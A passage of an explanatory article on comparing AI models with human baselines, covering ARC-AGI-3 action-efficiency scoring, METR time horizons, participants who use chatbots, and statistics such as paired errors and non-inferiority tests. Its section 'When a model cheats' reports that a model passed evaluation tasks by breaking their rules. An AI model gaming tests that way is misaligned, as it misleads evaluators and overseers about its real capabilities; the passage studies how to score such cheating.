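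The format mattered much less once the model had the other aids. When Han and colleagues put grids back into the complete system, the model did about as well as with pictures, perhaps because the other aids made up for the awkward format.

Claude Opus 5 scored 100 with the complete system and needed 57.4% fewer actions than people playing for the first time. The games were new to the people in San Francisco, but developers can prepare for the public games, and the foundation does not accept scores on them as a measure of progress.

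### METR's paid professionals

METR, which measures how long a software task AI agents can complete, needed people for much longer work. Kwa and colleagues describe its *baseliners*, the people whom METR timed on the tasks. For the longer tasks, they were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

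The human baseliners worked in the same software environment as the agents, while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR discarded attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. It paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

Conditions differed for some tasks. On the seven RE-Bench research tasks, people had eight hours to get the best result they could, with AI tools allowed. Their average result became the standard agents had to meet, so AI help may have set it too high and made the agents look worse. For tasks that take only seconds, METR timed its own employees with a purpose-built web app, because ordinary recording would have added more time than the tasks themselves took.

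METR's researchers also watched 50 of the recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. If a person spends six minutes of a ten-minute task on instructions, an agent that completes the task has done programming that takes a person four minutes.

People often failed the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes in 558 attempts at RE-Bench and HCAST, a set of tasks lasting from a minute to many hours, which is a success rate of 51%. Their appendix gives the same 286 successes in about 460 attempts for HCAST alone, which would make the rate 62%. On tasks that take seconds, people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts.

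METR estimates how long a task takes people using only successful attempts. Suppose ten people try a task. Five finish in 3 hours, and the other five would need 12 hours but give up. METR would rate this as a 3-hour task. If everyone had finished, the geometric mean, which METR uses to average times, would have been √(3 × 12), or 6 hours. An agent that completes the task therefore gets credit for half as much human work as it should.

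### The task contributor's criticism

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises this problem. People could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, had an incentive to do so, and mostly had to stop after eight hours, so the measured times are probably too short, especially for hard tasks.

The contributor trusted METR's estimates even less. Nobody had completed the contributor's own task under METR's conditions, so its estimated length depended mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the number was higher. METR's data also listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

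These errors could make progress look faster than it is. If measured times are too short, estimated times are too long, and the estimated tasks are mostly the harder ones, the gap between easy and hard tasks looks too wide. A model that moves from the easy tasks to the hard ones then appears to have improved more than it has. But the trend hardly changed when the contributor left out the estimated tasks.

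Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts partly because people often fail for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise. They acknowledge that this makes the task times too short, and that their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

In Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, boredom is a performance constraint, while a lack of expertise is a gap in competence. Leaving out bored people makes sense when measuring how long the work takes. But if many experienced professionals can't do a task at all, that matters to anyone comparing them with an agent. METR could use its recordings to count the two kinds of failure separately.

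If METR counted every failure by its human baseliners, as it does for models, their time horizon would be about 1.5 hours, although they could work for up to eight. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because of how the baseliners were paid. That explanation is probably right, but it also means the study can't show how often professionals would succeed if they had a good reason to persist.

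In direct replies to the contributor, one METR researcher wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people and had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the uncertainty acceptable, though he would have liked measured times for every task. Another wrote that METR was most confident that an exponential trend exists, less confident in its exact speed, and least confident in the time horizons themselves. That ranking seems right, because if every task time is too short by the same proportion, each horizon is wrong but the trend is unaffected.

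### When participants use AI

Researchers measured most older human baselines before chatbots were common. Participants in a new study may ask a chatbot for the answers, which would make the human score partly a model's score.

Suppose people working alone average 60% on a test and the model scores 80%. If one in ten participants copies the model's answers, the measured human average is 62%. If eight in ten do, it is 76%, and the measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 4. The model then looks roughly human-level because the developer is mostly comparing it with its own answers.

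The best measurement of how often this happens comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026), which studied 408 workers on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. All of them used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories. The researchers matched the histories with 712,930 submissions to studies between December 2022 and February 2026, and used a model to identify chats that had helped with an answer.

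Only 1.0% of submissions showed AI help, with no sign of an increase over time. About 68% of the workers had used it at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only about 11% of those asked a direct question admitted ever having used AI on a study, so asking participants is probably not a reliable check.

The 1% figure is reassuring for online research, but less so for benchmarks. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer and better-paid tasks, and human baseline tasks are often both. About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, which most benchmarks test. The figure also leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers used as well. However, the study sampled weekly ChatGPT users, so the figure may be too high for Prolific as a whole.

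AI use can be much more common on other recruitment websites. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys with 250 participants and found that the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Measures such as asking people not to use AI or disabling copy and paste reduced its use but did not necessarily improve the data. Someone who can't paste an answer may type it out from another screen, or give a careless answer instead.

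Researchers don't often catch or punish it either. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, workers were paid for 99.6% of their assisted submissions, including all 60 reviewed cases in which the instructions clearly prohibited AI. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended answers, so it would miss a participant who asks a chatbot whether the answer is A or B. About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers.

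Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, since a person composing an answer normally types unevenly and makes corrections. Sehgal and colleagues also suggest checking workers' records across many studies, because a few people are responsible for most of the problem. A developer testing a small group of pharmacists would do better to supervise them in person or record their screens, because with only ten participants, one person who copies everything can move the average by several points.

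### Estimates in place of people

As tasks get longer, developers increasingly estimate rather than measure how long people would take. METR's January 2026 update had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, compared with 6 of 14 in the previous version. The additional tasks made the upper end of the scale more precise in one sense, but a larger share of the human times there now depended on judgement.

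METR based its earlier estimates on evidence such as how long its own quality checks had taken and how long people had needed for similar tasks. This is better than guessing, but the size of the errors is hard to know without timing people. Kwa and colleagues suspect, for example, that the annotators' estimates for SWE-bench Verified understate how long contractors take on the easier repairs.

The contributor found that estimated times had little effect on the trend in 2025, perhaps because models almost never completed those tasks. They warned that this could change as models improved. By January 2026, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Most of the human times for tasks near the upper end of that interval are estimates.

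A still cheaper substitute is to ask language models how long people would take. WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, took this approach because its designer could not afford to pay people to attempt them. Four models estimated how long a typical AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores on each task. Their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

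He also made his own estimates for three of the tasks before looking at the models' estimates. His were lower by a factor of about three for the easiest score and about eight for the hardest. The models' estimates gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 38 hours. Dividing that by three to eight gives about 5 to 13 hours, but this range depends on one person's guesses about three tasks.

The growth rate was more stable. Time horizons doubled about every 4.8 months with the models' estimates and every 5.7 months after he adjusted them to match his own. A constant error would not have affected the growth rate. But the models' estimates differed from his by more at the higher scores, which stretched the scale and made progress look somewhat faster.

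Estimates like these can be useful for following a trend, but a claim that a model does in an hour what takes a person a week requires timing a person on that work. A developer who can't afford to test people on every task could test them on a random sample and use the results to correct the estimates for the other tasks. The sample has to be random because the tasks that are cheapest to measure are usually short, and estimation errors on those may not resemble errors on the rest.

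## Turning human results into a scale

After the pharmacists and the model have taken the drug test, the developer can publish their scores as two percentages. Percentages work less well for a game that one player may finish in 20 moves and another in 200, or for a programming job, where people differ mainly in how long they take. Some evaluators have therefore built scales that take their unit from the human results. Google DeepMind has proposed percentile profiles, the ARC Prize Foundation compares numbers of moves, and METR uses hours of skilled work.

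### Scoring a game by its actions

The foundation's measure for its games without instructions is *relative human action efficiency*, or RHAE. An action is a move that affects the game, so a model's reasoning and tool calls don't count. If people need h actions to complete a level and the system needs a, then

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Without the square, the system that needs 20 actions would score 50%, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this would not separate nearly human play from clearly worse play.

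The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because the early levels are easy and a player can sometimes pass them by luck. In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15, so a system that matches people on levels 1 to 3 and fails the rest scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Beating people on those three levels wouldn't raise the score, because it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the average over all games.

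Here is a made-up game in which the system completes four of the five levels:

| Level (and weight) | People's actions | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 115% (156% without the maximum) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 0.00 |

The total is 4.90 out of 15, so the system scores about 33%. It could have scored up to 67% by playing the first four levels more efficiently.

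The paper's example game has five levels, but the public games have six to ten. Matching people on the first three levels earns 29% of the total score in a six-level game (6/21) and only 11% in a ten-level game (6/55).

### A maximum of 115% or 132%

The paper's text gives a range of 0% to 115% for each level, but its formula limits h/a to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows up to 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* states that a system "can receive at most 1.15" on a level, so the limit applies after squaring. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a harness for these games, also writes the formula this way.

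The difference matters when a system plays most levels very efficiently and one badly. Suppose it gets the maximum score on levels 1 to 4 of a five-level game. It can still score 100% for the game while using up to about 20% more actions than people on level 5 under the documented rule, or about 68% more under the paper's formula.

The official test also stops a system that uses five times as many actions as people on a level. The lowest possible score for a completed level is therefore 4%, and the example with 100 actions against 10 could not occur in the official test. The foundation considers this limit's effect negligible because such slow play earns almost nothing anyway. But players have to complete the levels in order, so a system stopped on level 2 of five cannot attempt levels 3 to 5, which carry 80% of the weight.

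### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the human baseline, h, came from the second-best of ten first-time players. The Decoder reports that the foundation left out the best player to avoid basing the standard on an exceptional performance. The foundation later switched to the median player on each level and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%.

ARC Prize says it made the first change because luck affected results. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a player who chose wrong could no longer finish in the fewest actions, however well they played afterwards. The second change helps players who comfortably beat the human standard on every level but one. Under the old maximum, their results on the other levels could not make up for the weak one, so they could not reach 100%.

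ARC Prize says the changes raised scores by about 0.5 percentage points for both people and AI, but the effect on a single level can be much larger. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player needs 16, a system that needs 20 gets 25% under the old rule and 64% under the new one.

"Median player" is also a loose term, because the ranking includes only players who completed the level. If four players complete it, the third-fastest sets the standard. In one public game, only 2 of 14 players completed the ninth and last level, so the slower of those two sets the standard for the level that carries the most weight.

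A score of 100% is therefore well above what an average participant would get. Five of the public games had exactly ten players, and ARC Prize lists how many levels each completed. In one of these games, four players completed all six levels, and the others completed 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Even with perfect efficiency, those ten people could have averaged at most 46%. The same calculation for all five games gives at most 67%.

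OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on private games in the standard test, according to results that Zeng and colleagues collected. The average participant may not have done much better, even though this score looks far below human level. The private games are harder than the public ones, so readers would need the human results on the private games to make the comparison.

### What the action count leaves out

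Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, has a model write a program that simulates the game and use it to plan moves. On one level, it searched 795 distinct simulated positions before finding a 15-move plan. Only moves in the real game count as actions. People also think before they move, but not on that scale. Counting only actions is sensible when each one is expensive, as in a laboratory experiment, but it is a poor measure of how much thinking a system needs.

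On the public games, Schema raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 99.2%, from 58.7% with an ordinary programming harness. The model finished every game in fewer actions than the human standard and used 57% as many overall. It still scored below 100% because efficiency on some levels could not fully make up for poor play on others. A system that saved far fewer actions could also have scored 99%, so RHAE can show that a system has reached the human standard but barely measures how far the system has exceeded it.

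### From actions to hours

METR measures the length of a software task by how long skilled people take to complete it, then estimates how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The calculation does not include the time the model takes.

For each task, t is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. METR normally has the model attempt each task about eight times and fits the curve

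p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the model's chance of success, and the logarithms are natural. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the *50% time horizon*. The other fitted number, β, determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80%, σ(x) must equal 0.8, which means that e^x is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Therefore

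β(log h − log t) = log 4, and t = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, then (1/4)^(1/0.86) is about 0.2, and the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. The same model has these predicted success rates:

| Time the task takes people | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

A manager who hears that this model has "a one-hour time horizon" might give it one-hour jobs and find that half of them fail. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real models were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. They had too few tasks to measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%, so the first row of the table comes from the formula, and METR could not confirm it for a real model.

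### The correction of March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting method penalised high values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. METR calls this a modelling mistake. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

A shallow curve lengthens a strong model's horizon because most of METR's tasks are shorter than that horizon. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. If β is 1, its 50% horizon is 2 × 4, or 8 hours. With the same result on two-hour tasks but a β of 0.9, the curve falls more slowly from 80% to 50%, and the horizon is about 9.3 hours.

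Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be shallow to account for the easy failures. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A developer comparing two models should therefore look at their success rates on tasks of different lengths as well as at h.

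METR also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Most of these alternative estimates still fell within METR's published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction.

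### Leaving out the people who fail

Failed human attempts don't affect a task's measured length, t, so tasks that many people give up on look shorter than they are, whereas a model's failed attempts do lower its success rate.

METR (2026) discusses using survival analysis, a method from medical research that would treat an attempt abandoned after 8 hours as evidence that the task takes more than 8 hours. This would increase the estimated task lengths. If every estimate doubled, every model's horizon would double too, even though the models' performance had not changed.

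Errors in the task times can also have the opposite effect and make horizons too long. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length. The tasks that appear longest are probably those whose times happened to come out too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would reduce those horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The two errors may partly cancel, though nobody knows by how much.

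Even perfectly measured times would not show how often people succeed. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours completes half of the tasks that take people eight hours. Whether that is better or worse than people depends on how many people fail those tasks, which the formula does not include.

### Where the model's curve crosses people's

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using the human failures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits the same kind of curve to METR's baseliners and finds the task length at which the model's curve crosses theirs. Below that length the model is more reliable than the baseliners, and above it they are more reliable. If the model has the values h₁ and β₁ and people have h₂ and β₂, the curves cross at the length t where

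log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂)/(β₁ − β₂).

The baseliners' 50% horizon was 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5. But the baseliners' success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, so they did better than GPT-5 on tasks longer than about 4.5 hours.

The argument for this measure is that nobody knows whether people could complete half of the month-long tasks METR's trend implies. If METR's human curve continued that far, they would complete about 3%, and it seems odd to require 50% of a "human-level" model. However, most baseliners had to stop after eight hours, so the 3% is a long extrapolation.

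Measured this way, model horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Over a year, they grew by a factor of about 80 instead of 3.4. Part of the difference comes from the formula. As the model's slope approaches the human slope, β₁ − β₂ approaches zero and the crossing point grows without limit, even if the model improves at a steady pace.

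This happened with Claude Opus 4.5. The post's slopes per doubling of task length are 0.38 for people, 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.40 for Claude. The crossing point for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 440 minutes, compared with its METR 50% horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. Claude's was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. With these rounded figures, a slope of 0.42 instead of 0.40 would put Claude's crossing point at about 16 years. The post warns against taking the 444 billion literally.

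The crossing point depends just as much on the human curve, which puts people's chance of success on 16-hour tasks at 22%. If better-motivated people had a 50% chance, and only the slope of the human curve changed, Claude's crossing point would drop to 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes under the same assumption. So if people had tried harder, Claude might beat them only on short tasks instead of on every practical task, and might rank below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max instead of above it. METR's baseliners had a financial reason to give up on hard tasks, so the human curve is probably too low.

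The post also projects that models will become more reliable than people at every task length in September 2026 based on METR's human data, in December 2026 if people have a 50% chance of completing 16-hour tasks, and in April 2027 if they have an 80% chance. The dates are close together because the projection assumes growth that accelerates towards infinity. The statistical support for that assumption depends heavily on which models one includes. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another LessWrong post, finds that several growth curves fit METR's own horizons about equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

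The crossing point is more relevant to claims of human-level reliability, but METR's current human data are too weak to support it. The 50% horizon is more stable and suits comparisons between models. To use the crossing point properly, METR would need to pay people to persist, give them enough time, and record why they fail.

### When a model cheats

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a model that passes a task by breaking the task's rules. METR (2026) faced this decision in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and each scoring method gave a very different result.

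| How METR scores cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours |
| By discarding them | 71 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

The 95% interval is 5 to 40 hours when cheating counts as failure, and 13 to 11,400 hours when METR discards those attempts. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

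Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts (3/6), and 70% if cheating counts as success. A model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't solve honestly, in which case discarding those attempts removes mainly failures and makes the model look better. In Sol's case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

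The range is so wide partly because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30 hours. If a model passes most of the long tasks, honestly or by cheating, there is little data to show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates the 270 hours to nearly seven working weeks, which is about nine times as long as the longest task.

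Which model ranks higher also depends on the scoring rule. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in an earlier METR evaluation. The best estimate for Sol is below that if cheating counts as failure, and far above it under either of the other rules. METR believes Sol is not far above the state of the art, but it bases this partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared. METR does not appear to have published a time horizon for a newer model.

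Counting cheating as failure is the best of the three scoring rules for measuring what a model can do without cheating. A hospital or software company can't use a result that only tricked a test. But this rule may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if cheating had been impossible. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the tasks again. Until then, publishing all three results, as METR did, shows readers how much the estimate depends on the scoring rule.

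METR treats people differently, discarding a baseliner's attempt if the person used forbidden AI tools. This is reasonable when the attempt is used only to estimate how long a task takes, because a time obtained by cheating is no use for that. It would be unfair in a comparison of success rates. If our developer discards the answers that pharmacists secretly looked up but marks the model's answers wrong when it used forbidden searches, part of any gap between their success rates will come from the scoring.

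## What a report must show before it says "human-level"

Suppose the developer extends the drug test to 200 questions, and the model scores 82% while pharmacists score 80%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that a different pharmacist answered each question. Before the report calls the model human-level, it has to show how much the result could change with new questions, other pharmacists or another run of the model, because any of these could erase the 2-point lead.

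### How much chance can change a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. On that assumption, the calculation used for the 100-question test gives standard errors of 2.7 percentage points for the model and 2.8 for the pharmacists. Halving these errors would take four times as many questions.

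NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) uses *benchmark accuracy* for performance on the questions in the benchmark and *generalized accuracy* for performance on the larger set of questions they represent. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that a model is as good as a pharmacist concerns generalized accuracy, because hospitals will ask the model questions that aren't in the benchmark.

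This calculation gives too small an error when questions come in groups. Say the 200 questions consist of five about each of 40 patients. A model that misreads one patient's record may get all five wrong. If it always got all five right or all five wrong, the test would in effect have 40 questions, and the standard error would be 6.1 points instead of 2.7. For such tests Miller recommends the clustered standard error,

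clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j from the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this raised the standard error for a real model from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Human answers also come in groups, because most studies have a few people answer many questions. Suppose ten pharmacists each answered all 200 questions, and their scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of their average is 8/√10, or 2.5 points, and a 95% interval for the profession's average on these questions runs from about 74% to 86%. A developer who treated the 2,000 answers as independent would understate the standard error as 0.9 points. To narrow the interval, the developer would have to recruit more pharmacists, because adding questions would hardly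 help.

A model may also answer the same question differently on another attempt. If x is its chance of getting a given question right, σ² is the variance of a single answer around that chance, and the model attempts each question K times, then

variance of the score = (variance of x + average σ²/K)/n.

Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts reduce the variance of the average score by a third and six reduce it by five ninths. No number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

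How much repeated attempts or extra questions improve precision depends on the test. NIST compared two tasks, reading simple tables and spotting invalid arguments, on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. Compared with the argument task, results on the table task varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to the next. Repeated attempts would therefore improve precision more on the argument task, and extra questions would improve it more on the table task.

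Developers can also make a model give the same answer each time by lowering its *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness. Miller advises against using this to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour being tested. A true/false question that the model normally gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and one it normally gets right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong.

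### Comparing answers question by question

If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(2.7² + 2.8²), or 3.9 points. The 95% interval for the model's lead is 2 ± 1.96 × 3.9, so it runs from −5.6 to +9.6 points.

The developer can do better because the model and the pharmacists answered the same questions. Suppose the results were these:

| | Pharmacist right | Pharmacist wrong |
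|---|---|---|
| Model right | 145 | 19 |
| Model wrong | 15 | 21 |

Only the 34 questions on which they differ say anything about who is better. Miller gives the paired standard error as

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × r),

where r is the correlation between the two sets of results. Here r is about 0.45, the standard error falls to 2.9 points, and the interval narrows to between −3.7 and +7.7.

Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because models tend to miss the same questions. The overlap between people and models may be smaller. When NIST estimated the difficulty of the GPQA Diamond questions for 22 models, the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Either people and models struggle with different questions, or the writers judged difficulty badly. If r were zero for the drug test, pairing would not reduce the variance. The developer should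 therefore report r or, better, publish the results for each question.

### "No significant difference" is not equality

Both intervals include zero, so the developer could truthfully write that the model's score "does not differ significantly" from the pharmacists'. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, although many readers would take it that way, because a poor enough test can miss even a large difference. With 20 questions, if a model scores 60% and the pharmacists score 80%, the interval for the difference runs from −48 to +8 points, which also includes zero. A developer who relied on this phrase could more easily claim parity by asking fewer questions.

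A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the developer. Medical researchers use it when a new treatment only has to be almost as good as the old one. The developer chooses a margin M, the largest shortfall that would still be acceptable, and may claim that the model is "not meaningfully worse" only if

d − 1.96 × SE > −M,

where d is the model's score minus the human score. With a margin of 5 points and the unpaired figures, the left side is −5.7, so the model fails even though it scored higher than the pharmacists. This doesn't show that it is worse. The data are compatible with a model that is almost 6 points behind and with one that is almost 10 points ahead.

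| Claim about the model | Where the 95% interval must lie | Unpaired (−5.7 to +9.7) | Paired (−3.7 to +7.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than pharmacists | Above 0 | Not shown | Not shown |
| At most 5 points worse | Above −5 | Not shown | Shown |
| Within 5 points either way | Between −5 and +5 | Not shown | Not shown |

The result also depends on how much risk of error the developer accepts. Using 1.96 leaves a 2.5% chance of passing a model whose true shortfall is exactly 5 points. Some researchers accept a 5% chance and use 1.645 instead. The unpaired lower limit is then −4.5, and the same model passes with the same answers. So the developer has to fix the margin, the error rate and the method of analysis before anyone sees the scores, or it could try different combinations until the model passes.

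The margin should depend on how the model will be used. If a hospital asks 10,000 drug questions a year, 5 points means 500 more wrong answers. That may be tolerable for questions about stomach upsets but not for drug combinations that can stop a patient's heart, so the developer might test those separately with a margin of 1 point. The margin should also be smaller than the differences in skill that "human-level" is meant to convey. If final-year students average 76%, a 5-point margin would let a model no better than a student count as level with pharmacists. Developers should compare the next version of the model with the pharmacists again, because if each version only has to come within 5 points of the last, the standard can fall from 80% to 75% and then to 70%.

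A test that can establish a narrow margin has to be large. Suppose the model and the pharmacists are in truth equally good, at 80%. For an 80% chance of establishing the 5-point margin, the developer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.32/0.05² ≈ 1,000 questions,

where 0.32 is the variance of the difference on a single question. Pairing with a correlation of 0.45 brings this down to about 550. Miller uses the same kind of formula to plan comparisons between models and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions.

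The number of people tested can be an even tighter limit than the number of questions. With the ten pharmacists described above, a model as good as they are would have only about an even chance of passing, however many questions the test contained. The developer would need more than 20 pharmacists to raise that chance to 80%.

### What STREAM requires

Readers can check calculations like these only if the developer publishes the numbers. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the August 2025 reporting standard, sets a minimum for each item and a higher bar for full credit. For a human baseline, the minimum includes the participants' score, who they were, and how they took the test. Full credit requires the uncertainty of the human score, a reason for the choice of statistic, and the time people spent on a typical question. The developer also has to disclose any differences between the tests given to people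 and to the model, such as whether people answered a shortened version or only the questions in their own field.

The standard includes invented sample text that shows why these details matter. In it, a model scores 47.3%, with an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, and 15 experts score 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. The interval for the difference puts the model roughly 3 to 26 points behind, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the two scores' intervals overlap slightly. The model reaches 63.7% with better supporting software, more computing time and credit for the best of five answers. Although this is above the experts' 62%, it doesn't show that the model usually outperforms an expert. The higher figure is relevant for a safety test because a criminal can also try five times.

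A developer without a human baseline has to explain its absence and give readers another point of comparison. It might ask a panel of specialists which scores would worry them. Comparing the model only with a more capable model is riskier. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each stronger model makes the next one look harmless.

Under the standard, the developer should also state which results would have led it to a different conclusion, and whether it registered those conditions beforehand. For a claim of human-level performance, the non-inferiority margin would be one of these conditions. If publishing details would help an attacker, the developer can show them to an independent body that confirms them publicly.

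### What three developers reported

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, and eight of those in full. Individual tests met fewer. No test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, while the best-documented test met 11 of 20 in the o3 report and 11 of 23 in the Claude report.

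All three reports used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for this test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. A non-inferiority test needs both, so readers could not run one from any of the three reports.

Reed and colleagues used published results to fill in the human scores missing from the Gemini report. Gemini scored above the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on three others. Its results look much more significant next to these scores than next to those of earlier Gemini models. But a score within the margin of error doesn't show that Gemini matches the experts. The experts also took a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to find every correct option instead of just one.

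The same change of format affected the o3 report. On the easier version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When the test's designers ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for facts or for detailed plans. A score near 50% on 33 questions also has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

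None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how the developer had elicited the model's best performance, or concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusions. Reed and colleagues helped write the standard they applied, and they accept that other readers might score some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. The reports are well over a year old, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had been getting more detailed.

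### Evaluation cards

*Evaluation Cards*, proposed in June 2026, is a public tool meant to make such gaps visible across the whole field. It collects benchmark results from many sources and attaches a standard record to each. The record shows who reported the score, whether anyone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, and whether other testers got a similar result. The tool also traces a score to its exact source, so readers can see, for example, that a claim that GPT-5 achieves 99.4% on "MATH" refers to a 500-question version of that benchmark.

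The tool assigns no grades, but its first survey suggests that current reporting is poor. The survey covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, most often the temperature or the limit on answer length. When a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers' records contained none. Some settings may exist in documents that the tool did not collect. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark, though the tool is too new for many people to have filled it in.

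98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Separate organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of them. Chance could explain some of these differences, because the tool applies the same threshold to tests of every size, and two runs of a 200-question test can easily differ by 5 points. Still, a reader who finds a single score can't tell how close another organisation's result would be.

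### Who runs the test

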